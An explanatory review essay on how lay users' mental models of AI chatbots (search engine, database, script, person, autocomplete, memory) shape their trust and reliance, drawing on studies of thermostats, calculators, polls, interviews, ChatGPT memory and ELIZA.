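# How lay users' mental models of AI systems shape trust and risk judgement

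## What mental models, trust and reliance are

Most people who use AI chatbots have no training in how the programs work. They have informal ideas of what a chatbot is and can do, which psychologists call mental models. A person's mental model affects whether she believes what the chatbot writes, what she tells it, and what she lets it do for her.

A user tells a chatbot that she has leeks, eggs and half a packet of feta, and asks for a recipe. She decides that the suggested forty minutes in the oven is too long and takes the dish out after twenty-five. Then, in the same window, she asks the chatbot to clear out her inbox, which she connected to it a month ago. The screen looks the same, but she could judge the recipe before she used it, whereas the chatbot may delete ten years of mail before she has checked anything. She might picture the chatbot as a careful secretary or as a search engine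 with a delete key, and either picture was good enough for the recipe. With the inbox, she will expect a secretary to set aside anything that looks like a contract, but she will write out exact rules for a search engine.

### Mental models and folk theories

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events, according to *What are mental models?*, an explainer by researchers in the field. Two books titled *Mental Models* came out in 1983. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that one treated the subject in general and the other collected studies of particular domains such as heat and electricity.

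The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued in *Mental models* that people reason by manipulating inner replicas of a situation, rather than by applying rules of logic as earlier theories had held. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) describes an experiment that shows how this can lead to errors. Participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and that some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drink wine, which does not follow. Other participants read the same puzzle with "Italians" in place of "wine-drinkers", and very few of them concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians. Johnson-Laird's explanation is that people build one model of the situation and search hard for another only if the first leads to a preposterous conclusion. If readers treat chatbot answers the same way, they will scrutinise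 a plausible wrong answer much less than an absurd one.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter on everyday devices, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguishes between the system itself, the conceptual model and the mental model. The conceptual model is the accurate and complete account that an engineer or teacher draws up. The user forms the mental model by using the system. Norman writes that mental models "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not)", but that they have to work. He found that they were incomplete and unstable, and that users mixed up the rules for different devices.

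Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud. They pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, whichever calculator they had. The plain four-function calculator needed two presses to clear everything before a new problem, while the more elaborate ones needed none. People were unsure which rule applied to which calculator, but it hardly mattered, because pressing CLEAR several times works on all of them and takes a second. A mental model can therefore have large gaps and still be useful, provided that it leads to the right action in the situations the user usually meets. The gaps showed in the middle of a problem, when people hesitated to press CLEAR for fear of erasing something they needed.

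Norman also distinguishes the user's mental model from the researcher's account of it. Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people do and what they say when asked. These two kinds of evidence can disagree.

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, defined a "folk theory" as an explanation that a social group shares and that its members pick up from everyday experience or from each other. The definition came from interviews in which people disagreed about how home heating controls work. Kempton called such an explanation a theory because it applies to many similar situations, yields predictions and guides behaviour. It differs in this report from a mental model, which an individual holds.

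Kempton studied how people think thermostats work. Some think the thermostat switches the furnace on and off to keep a set temperature, which is roughly what heating engineers think. Others hold what Kempton called a "valve theory", in which the thermostat works like a tap or a gas pedal and a higher setting makes the heat come faster. One informant, Bill, called himself ignorant about thermostats but then described a complete valve theory, including rules for operating the thermostat. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of this theory. The evidence for the estimate was thin: focused interviews with 12 people, a survey of residents of 38 Welsh houses in which 62% gave the valve answer, and questions to 43 college students, of whom 24% to 46% gave it, depending on what the interviewer had asked before.

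The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works, but it correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel, because a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One informant's husband, reasoning from the engineers' theory, wrongly insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, since the furnace would have to warm everything up again in the morning. He was right that the thermostat is a switch, but he had no theory of heat loss. People who hold the valve theory do adjust the dial needlessly, and they waste some fuel when they forget to turn it back down. The theory is also hard to dislodge. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of it. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later study of British homes, again found distinct and inaccurate models, though Kempton's types did not cover all of them.

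Kempton contrasted folk theories with the theories of specialists. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" more broadly, to describe a kind of explanation regardless of the speaker's education. A researcher who dismisses a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and then to follow instructions) as "just autocomplete" can therefore hold a folk theory too. This usage seems better for AI, where researchers and journalists repeat each other's slogans.

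### Trust and reliance

Suppose the user with the crowded inbox pictures a careful secretary. That belief supports an expectation that her mail will be safe, which may or may not lead her to click "allow". Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery, calls this kind of expectation trust and this kind of action reliance. Trust is an attitude in which someone expects a person or system acting for them to serve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or accepting the answer.

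Lee and See borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors affect every step, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or trust herself more to do the job by hand. People may also rely on a system despite doubts, as when someone with a deadline in ten minutes pastes in an answer that she half doubts.

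Definitions differ on which step of the chain counts as trust. A widely cited 1995 definition by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treats trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two definitions, combines them by proposing that people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. On this account, the user can trust her chatbot as much after the recipe as before it and still refuse to give it access to her inbox, because she sees more risk in doing so.

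The distinction between trust and reliance determines what a study's evidence can show. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) defines trust as "calibrated reliance", which conflates the two, and measures it by asking 115 students at the University of Edinburgh for ratings from 1 to 5. Frequent users averaged 3.43 and infrequent users 2.85. These ratings measure attitudes, so they can't show whether frequent users were accepting more wrong answers or had learned from practice which answers to accept.

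People can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave these errors their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and repeated false alarms commonly cause it. (They add a third term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without considering the people left to do the rest of it.) In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

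Good reliance depends partly on calibration, the match between how reliable a user thinks a system is and how reliable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also consider how specific trust is. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally to suggest recipes and to handle her mail has trust of low specificity. Her trust could match the chatbot's average reliability but be too high for one task and too low for the other.

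Chatbot users mostly lack the help that machine operators get in calibrating their trust. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) point out that a plant operator has formal training, written procedures and long experience of watching the machine perform, whereas a chatbot user has mainly the conversation to judge by. They conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher, quicker to form and worse calibrated than trust in industrial automation. The paper is a position paper with no new data, so the comparison is better read as a hypothesis.

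### Measuring the two errors

Two conditional probabilities put numbers on the errors:

- over-reliance = P(user accepts | answer wrong)
- under-reliance = P(user rejects | answer right)

Say a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, of which 80 are right. She accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
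| Answer wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Her over-reliance is 14/20, or 70%, and her under-reliance is 4/80, or 5%. Of the 90 answers she keeps, 76 are right, which is 84%. If she had accepted every answer, 80% would have been right, so her checking helps a little.

The overall acceptance rate would not have shown this. A second user who rejects every tenth answer unread also accepts 90 in 100, but on average keeps 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones, which is over-reliance of 90% and under-reliance of 10%. Calibration alone does not prevent over-reliance. A third user correctly believes that four in five answers are right but cannot tell which. If mistakes do little harm, this user can sensibly accept every answer, and over-reliance is then 100%. Reducing it requires some way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

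The number of mistakes a user makes depends on the chatbot's accuracy as well as on both rates. If accuracy rose to 95 in 100 and the first user's rates stayed the same, accepted wrong answers would fall from 14 to 3.5 on average, while rejected right ones would rise from 4 to 4.75, making under-reliance the more frequent error. In practice the rates would probably change, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot and a user who rarely sees one may stop looking for them.

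Under-reliance gets less attention, but it may forfeit much of the benefit of AI advice. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The scores do not show whether physicians rejected good suggestions or never got them from the model. A follow-up trial used the same cases, but the physician and the AI assessed each one independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. Physicians working this way scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources.

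The same measures apply to an AI system's actions, with slightly different definitions. Accepting means approving an action or letting it stand, and "right" means what the user wanted done. Actions on an inbox are harder to score than answers to quiz questions, because only the owner can tell which messages mattered, and she may not find out for a year.

### What is behind the chat window

Identifying the errors in a user's mental model requires what Norman called a conceptual model. Lin provides a deliberately small one and uses it to diagnose six common misconceptions, but it also plainly describes how a chatbot produces a reply.

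Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model returns a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The trained weights hold a compressed, lossy record of patterns in the text and contain no table of ready-made replies.

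Developers then train the model further on example instructions with good responses, and use human raters' preferences between responses as a signal of which outputs to favour. This second stage changes the same weights as the first, so the helpful manner and the refusals are not a separate layer that can be removed, although a product may add its own filters. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the model does not learn from a conversation as it happens.

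When the user presses enter, the product around the model assembles an input called the context. It typically holds the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results the product has fetched, and the new request. The context has a maximum length, and the model has only the context and its weights to work from. The model returns probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule picks either the most likely token or one drawn partly at random. The chosen token joins the sequence, and the step repeats until the reply is complete. Because the choice can be random, a request with the same leeks and feta can produce a different recipe on another evening.

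If developers have connected tools, the product's software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as searching the web or deleting a list of messages, instead of showing it to the user as text. The software runs the command and adds the result to the context for the next round. Products that repeat this cycle towards a goal the user has set are called agents. The model produced tokens in the same way for the recipe shown on the screen and the inbox request sent to the mail program.

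Tools also change how good the answers are. Lin's example is GeneGPT, an early system that connected an existing language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A user who wants to calibrate her trust therefore has to consider the specific product and which tools are switched on, not just the model's brand name.

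The word "memory" refers to three things in such a product. The weights hold traces of the training text. The context holds the current conversation, and the model can no longer access whatever drops out of it. Outside the model, the company may keep logs, a user profile or uploaded files, and the product can copy pieces of these into a later context. If the company also uses its logs for training, traces of a conversation can end up in the weights of a future model. So after the chatbot clears the inbox, the text of a deleted message may remain in the context, and perhaps in a log that the user has never seen.

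## What lay users believe about how chatbots work

Most people do not picture a chatbot as a program that generates text one token at a time. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. Given four answers, 45% chose looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% chose a person in the background writing each reply. The remaining 28% chose guessing which words should come next from learned patterns, which is the closest to how the systems work.

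*How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalysed the dataset behind the institute's own report, which concentrated on attitudes to AI. In the reanalysis, 86% of respondents said that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Fewer knew how the systems learn to write. While 39% chose reading huge amounts of text, 33% thought that programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is partly right, since developers also train models on example responses.

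Using chatbots seems to teach people little about how chatbots work. Among regular users, 27% chose the next-word answer and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Kempton's informants had also used their thermostats for years without learning how they worked. People can keep a wrong theory despite a lot of practice if it rarely leads to a visible mistake.

*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust them too much, because they take them for verified facts. This is plausible, but the post doesn't test it, and people may well imagine a database that contains errors. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), which surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Fewer people know the term "hallucination". In the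 Searchlight poll, 51% knew that it means something the AI has made up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%), but this gap may be due to chance, since the poll's margin of error is 3.2 points for the full sample and larger for subgroups.

### How researchers find out what people believe

A closed question such as Searchlight's makes it easy to compare thousands of people, but they have to choose among prewritten answers. The four shares add up to 100%, so nobody is counted as not knowing. The results don't distinguish people with a settled theory from those who had never thought about the matter and chose "database" because it sounded most sensible. The wording may also have pushed people away from the right answer, since "guessing" sounds like an odd thing for a useful product to do. And "looking up" is partly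 right for a chatbot that searches the web.

Open-ended questions avoid some of this. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI TOPLINE* (2026), 29% of respondents named chatbots as the first type of AI that came to mind and 3% named search engines, though the question was about associations rather than how AI works. Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), then transcribed and sorted them. Nobody appears to have used this method yet to ask a large sample how a chatbot produces an answer. Doing so would be a good check on the 45%.

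Most of the detailed evidence comes from interviews and from think-aloud sessions like Norman's calculator sessions. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) used both methods with 20 participants. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) used both with 16, and added ratings and conversation logs. These methods let researchers notice when participants contradict themselves, which a poll with one question on the subject can't do. But they can also create beliefs, because someone who has to explain why a chatbot chose a certain website may work out a theory on the spot and never think of it again.

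Studies of this size are much better at showing which beliefs exist than at showing how common they are. If one person in ten holds a belief, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen participants holds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and with 16 participants it is 81%. Six of Degachi and colleagues' 16 participants compared the chatbot to a human, but even if the 16 had been a random sample, the share in the population could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%.

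Neither sample was random. Seymour and colleagues recruited students at King's College London, 17 of them women, with an average age of 25. Degachi and colleagues recruited through their own contacts. Of the 14 who gave their details, 13 had a master's degree and six worked in or studied computer science. On average, the 16 participants rated their technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10, so some of them hardly count as lay users. If people like these are confused about how a chatbot works, the general public is probably no clearer, but the two studies cannot show which confusions are most common among the public.

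### The chatbot as a search engine

The lookup model is close to correct for a chatbot that can search the web. Seymour and colleagues studied people using Copilot, the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. All the participants had used other conversational systems, such as ChatGPT or Siri, but none had used Copilot. They looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, then planned a weekend visit to a local city that included a museum and a restaurant. They most often thought that Copilot ran a web search on the prompt and summarised the results. This was roughly right, because Copilot searched Microsoft's Bing and gave the results to OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote the answer.

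The set-up probably encouraged this belief. Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked, and the researchers took several of their questions from an earlier study of web search. Still, the participants reasoned from the search-engine model on their own. They agreed that Copilot picked its results by popularity, but differed on whether that meant a high rank on Google, the most clicks, the claim repeated most often across sources, or the answer earlier users had liked.

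Users also applied habits from web search, and some of these were useful. Several suspected that companies might pay to have their links included. When Copilot cited Microsoft's own pages, users saw this as normal business practice.

The search-engine model fails when the language model writes the summary. Unlike a search engine, which links to pages that people wrote, a language model can produce a sentence that none of the retrieved pages supports. Many participants also expected the same question to get the same answer on another day if the sources had not changed, but the product picks tokens partly at random.

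The participants knew that chatbots make things up, and they commonly said they would check anything with real consequences. But citations made this weakness easy to overlook. For matters of fact, participants trusted the links regardless of which website they led to, and most felt no need to open them. One said that if the answer gave her what she needed, "I don't want to spend more time on it".

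Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and praised one of the citations because it came from a National Health Service trust. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to offer training in how to talk to people in distress, under the name "Sage & Thyme". The participant was confused but still thought the health claims were right because they seemed logical, and only then began to wonder. As in Johnson-Laird's restaurant puzzle, a plausible conclusion had discouraged further checking.

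Seymour and colleagues point out that students learn to expect a citation to support the sentence it follows, so other people may trust links less. Their other argument, which doesn't depend on the sample, is that the model that writes the answer also attaches the citations and can get both wrong. In the saved conversations, the spurious footnotes looked as plausible as the errors in the text, so users who took the presence of a link as proof were not protected by it. Those who did intend to check usually named Google, where they might find the same pages behind the chatbot's errors. Checking there can still expose a sentence that the model made up, but it is a poor test of whether the source is right.

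### Prompting habits and self-blame

Almost every participant in the Copilot study had a method for writing prompts, and the methods conflicted. Some included as much detail as possible because they believed this would produce a more detailed answer. Others split a task into several short prompts because they thought the system misses details in long ones. Some started with a broad request and refined it, while others kept everything short and direct. Others wrote as they would to a person because the system replies like one.

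They had picked up these methods by trial and error, from friends and on social media. One had repeatedly looked up prompts online and learned to tell ChatGPT to assume it was an expert before it read her paper. Nobody mentioned guidance from the companies that make the products. Trial and error is an unreliable way to learn prompting because the wording and the random choice of tokens both affect the answer. A user who rewrites a prompt and gets a better reply can't tell whether the new wording helped or whether the old prompt would have done as well on a second try.

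When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, participants frequently blamed themselves for not writing a more specific or "defensive" prompt. They were sometimes right, since wording does matter. But a user who blames her own phrasing for every bad answer has no reason to think the system is less reliable, so her trust stays too high however many errors she sees.

### Holding several models at once

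The participants in Degachi and colleagues' study had all regularly used chatbots for search over the previous year. They compared chatbots to autocomplete, digital assistants, older rule-based chatbots and people, and disagreed about whether chatbots were like search engines. Most knew that chatbots use a language model trained on data from the internet, but 11 of the 16 participants could not say how the data, the model and their own question combined to produce an answer.

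One participant explained that the system calculates the probability of the next word from its training data, but later said that it takes the question, finds resources "in this database" and assembles a response. Many participants could describe the technology fairly well in general but could not use that description to explain a particular answer, so they fell back on the idea of a database. A poll would have recorded only one of the first participant's two explanations, depending on how the question was worded.

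The researchers also tested whether the screen could teach people a better model. They built four versions of a chatbot on GPT-4, each of which searched the web before it answered:

- The first showed only the answer.
- The second added links to the sources.
- The third also showed the search query into which the software had turned the user's question.
- The fourth added a line stating whether the source documents contained the answer.

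Participants used all four, in this order, to find a recipe substitution, explore an art movement, choose an email service and identify a mushroom.

Participants liked the links and often clicked on them, unlike most of Seymour and colleagues' students. But only three inferred from the links that the system had searched the web, and they already knew that chatbots could search. Some participants weren't sure what the links were for, because they had used chatbots that invented links or added them after writing the answer. The rewritten query was meant to show that the system drew on the earlier conversation, but nobody interpreted it that way. Participants instead found it useful for continuing the search in an ordinary search engine.

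Greater transparency did not raise satisfaction either. On a scale of 1 to 7, average satisfaction was 5.0 for the plain version, 4.6 with links, 3.4 with the query added and 4.3 for the fullest version. These differences are unreliable because there were only 16 participants and their scores varied widely. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so the drop may reflect tiredness or the bad answers people had already seen. The interviews are more informative. Participants who opened an irrelevant link became warier of later answers, as they should, while information about how the system worked helped mainly those who already understood it fairly well.

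Participants were sometimes too wary, becoming suspicious of answers that contradicted their assumptions even when the answers were correct and they knew little about the topic. This is likely to lead to under-reliance, because an answer that only confirms what a user already thought is of little use.

### Scripts and human advisers

Researchers have studied the belief in prewritten replies less than the search-engine model. The belief fits the customer-service bots that many people used first, and people who hold it can still predict some chatbot behavior correctly, such as the use of stock phrases to decline requests. But it implies that someone at the company wrote and approved each answer. A user who believes this may trust a medical answer as much as she would a printed leaflet. She may also never try an unusual request because she assumes nobody has written a reply to it, and so miss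 much of what the system can do.

Many lay users reason about chatbots as if they were people, though hardly any think a person is typing the replies. Degachi and colleagues' participants compared chatbots to entry-level assistants, domain experts, coworkers and salesmen. Such comparisons can work well. One participant reported double-checking everything because the assistant is entry-level. Others thought the chatbot wants to please and therefore oversells itself. Users who believe this can correctly predict that a leading question will tend to get agreement. Because developers train chatbots on human raters' preferences, comparing a chatbot to an eager-to-please salesman may predict this behaviour better than comparing it to a database.

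Saying that a chatbot "thinks" or "reads" is weak evidence that a person believes it does. People also say that a car doesn't want to start, without believing that it has desires. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that interviewees in the United States and India used words like "thinking" and "reading" because they lacked a vocabulary for how chatbots process information.

Thinking of a chatbot as a person misleads users when they expect the rest of a human relationship from it. In the Copilot study, many participants thought it best to tell the chatbot as much as possible, and one treated the exchange as a conversation with "a person in front of me". Another had asked for halal restaurants and realised that this could reveal her religion only when the interviewer raised privacy. None of the 20 participants asked Copilot what would happen to their data. Companies can make a similar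 mistake. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

### Autocomplete and other slogans

People who have read a little about language models often call them autocomplete. One participant in Degachi and colleagues' study explained chatbots to others as an extreme version of the word suggestions on a phone. This mental model is more accurate than picturing a database or a script. It correctly implies that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong, and that rewording a question can change the answer. When it misleads people, it usually makes them underestimate what the system can do.

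Lin traces this error to confusing how developers train a model with what the finished product does. Token prediction is the training task, but it sets no obvious limit on a product with tools. He notes that several dismissive slogans began as careful arguments and became folk theories when people repeated them as complete descriptions. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a critique of the models' scale, the origin of their data and the harms of human-like text. "A blurry JPEG of the web" was an analogy with file compression.

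Another slogan, that chatbots produce the average of the internet, is misleading because a model learns a distribution and each reply is one sample from it. If half the recipes for a dish give an oven temperature of 160 °C and half give 200 °C, a model trained on them would give about equal probability to 160 and 200 and almost none to the average, 180. Chatbots do often write blandly, but Lin attributes this mostly to companies' choices, such as settings that favour the most likely words and training that rewards a cautious manner. A system built on a model also doesn't have to perform like the average writer of its training text. On a test of questions about the scientific literature, PaperQA2, which finds and reads whole papers, answered with 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for human experts who had PhD-level training, full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

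The belief that models merely memorise their training data is a more technical version of the database theory. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous or boilerplate ones, which matters for copyright and privacy. But most output recombines patterns from many sources. Someone who expects copying will check a chatbot's essay for lifted sentences and may miss a borrowed argument that has been reworded. Lin finds the same problem in publishers' rules for authors, whose warnings focus more on reproducing large chunks of text than on uncredited paraphrase.

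Some people imagine that a chatbot's polite replies hide a neutral, uncensored model, which removing a filter would expose. This is only partly right for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In the official app, separate software interrupts or overwrites replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and an operator could switch that software off. But the developers also trained the model to refuse such questions or give the Chinese Communist Party's position. Outside groups have reduced these refusals by changing the model's weights, through further training or targeted editing. This produced a different model rather than uncovering a neutral one, and even the text used in the first stage of training has biases.

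The last of these disputes is whether language models think like humans or understand nothing. Lin regards both views as errors. Someone impressed by fluent conversation infers that the system has beliefs and feelings, while someone who knows about token prediction infers that it can't do anything that requires understanding. He advises asking which tasks the system performs reliably, and treating whether it has a mind as a separate question. He also asserts that current models lack human-like understanding and consciousness, but a user can follow his advice without accepting that claim.

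His paper is a conceptual argument with no new data on users, so it can't show how many lay people hold each belief or act on it. Degachi and colleagues' interviews contain hints of underestimation. Some participants considered chatbots unsuitable for anything involving mathematical reasoning. That judgement was reasonable for the products they had used, but it quickly went out of date. By 2025 researchers had tried AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with an automatic search, on 67 problems in research mathematics. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. A user who had merely noticed that her chatbot was bad at mathematics might have retested the next version, but one who had concluded from the word "autocomplete" that no such system could ever do mathematics would have had no reason to.

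### What users think a chatbot remembers

Beliefs about memory affect what people are willing to type. Lin describes two opposite misconceptions: that a chatbot learns from every conversation and keeps the user's secrets, and that it forgets everything immediately. People with either belief overlook the difference between the model's weights, its context and the records that a company stores outside the model. Lin cites *Users' expectations and practices with agent memory*, a 2025 paper by Jones and colleagues, as evidence that users misunderstand what each of the three stores and reuses.

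Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves notes about a user and adds relevant ones to later conversations. Most were students or graduates in their twenties, many of them in engineering. A substantial group believed that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. They opened a new chat to "reset" the system when it got stuck on a bad instruction. This often works, because a new chat starts with a nearly empty context. But the same belief could lead someone to think that closing the window deletes what they said.

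Others thought their conversations went straight into the model's training data. They worried more about privacy because they imagined that other users might one day see their information. They were wrong about the memory feature, but OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off, according to its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

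Another group, often with some technical background, came closest to how the feature worked. They described a system that summarises a conversation, picks out what seems worth keeping and stores it separately. Many people said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature. In a poll like Searchlight's, all of these people would have had to pick an answer.

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*. The users thought of ChatGPT's memory as more detailed and accurate than a human one, without emotions and unable to forget. Even so, most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it had stored about them. People can evidently believe that a system never forgets and still not expect it to have stored a particular remark.

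Records of what ChatGPT stored help explain the surprise. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed data that 80 regular users had requested from OpenAI and donated. The data contained 2,050 saved memories, from 65 of the users. ChatGPT saved 96% of these without the user's message including a term such as "remember", "save" or "note that". A search for such terms misses requests phrased in other ways, so the share of memories that users requested may be somewhat higher than 4%, but it is still likely to be small.

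About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. About 7% fell into the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators about three-quarters of the time on a sample. Of the entries, 84% were directly grounded in the conversation. A user who believes that ChatGPT saves only what she asks it to is wrong about nearly all of the entries, and she would learn this by reading the list.

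That remedy has since become less reliable. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Tom's Guide) describes a design OpenAI introduced in 2026 that continually rewrites what it holds about a user, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The user sees a summary instead of a list of separate notes, and OpenAI states that the summary may leave out details ChatGPT can still use. Depending on the user's plan and region, the memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. A user who correctly worked out in 2025 that memory was a list of notes may now be wrong, although the chat window has barely changed.

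A mistaken mental model does the most harm when a user tries to delete information. Suppose the user with the crowded inbox tells ChatGPT about a medical appointment, regrets it and deletes the chat. If ChatGPT had saved the appointment as a memory, that memory remains, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. If she deletes only the memory, the information is still in the chat. To remove it, she has to delete both, along with any file that mentions the appointment, and disconnect her email if it contains the clinic's confirmation. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

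## Why people respond to chatbots as if they had minds

Hardly any lay users think a person types a chatbot's replies, yet many write to it as though someone were there. People did much the same sixty years ago with ELIZA, a far simpler program. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described the program, which held conversations by typewriter at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and used a rule to split the sentence and insert parts of it into a stock reply. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who understands only the first two words of "I am very unhappy these days" and, wishing to seem interested, asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. The ranking drew on a little knowledge about people. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because someone who complains about everybody usually has a particular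 person in mind. A user who typed that everybody laughed at her might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". If ELIZA found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and credited it with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they had supplied themselves. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many, so this is an observation rather than an experimental result.

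He also said that the illusion ends when a speaker has made excuses for too many odd replies and decides that the other party isn't so clever after all. Present-day chatbots give far fewer odd replies that users would need to excuse.

### Politeness to a computer

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", out of habit and without asking whether the rules fit. They reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. They rejected anthropomorphism, by which they meant a sincere belief that the machine has human traits, as an explanation. They argued that people respond socially to computers without holding this belief.

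The best-known of these experiments, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the tutor on the same computer, and others did so on an identical one in the next room. People give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about himself than when someone else asks about him, and the students seemed to extend this courtesy to the machine. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with only ten students in each group. The computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer" rather than "I".

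Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment in the Netherlands with 132 participants, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) The sample was large enough to rule out a difference close to the original one, but not a small one. Heyselaar attributes the original result to novelty, because in the early 1990s even students who used computers daily had hardly ever seen one behave socially, whereas today's students have grown up with machines that do. This explanation contradicts the theory's originators, who thought that the response came from human evolution and that thirty years should make no difference to it.

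Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share data. The ratings fit this explanation, since both groups scored the tutor about as kindly as the polite group had in 1994. But comparing the two studies' averages is weak evidence, because the studies took place three decades apart and on different continents.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, despite a failed replication with a desktop computer, because chatbots are new and give off stronger social cues. Other experiments count against the theory's strongest form, in which people treat machines just as they treat each other. Schechtman and colleagues had participants hold a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some of them that they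 were talking to a person next door. Those who believed this did much more to build a relationship. In *One size fits all?* (2026), participants also treated robots less considerately than humans.

People may also develop habits that they use only with machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised version of the theory in which such habits gradually replace those borrowed from human conversation. This seems plausible for chatbots, since a user might type "shorter, no bullet points" but would not speak to a secretary that way. The same user may well keep some habits from human conversation, such as saying "please".

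### Which cues matter

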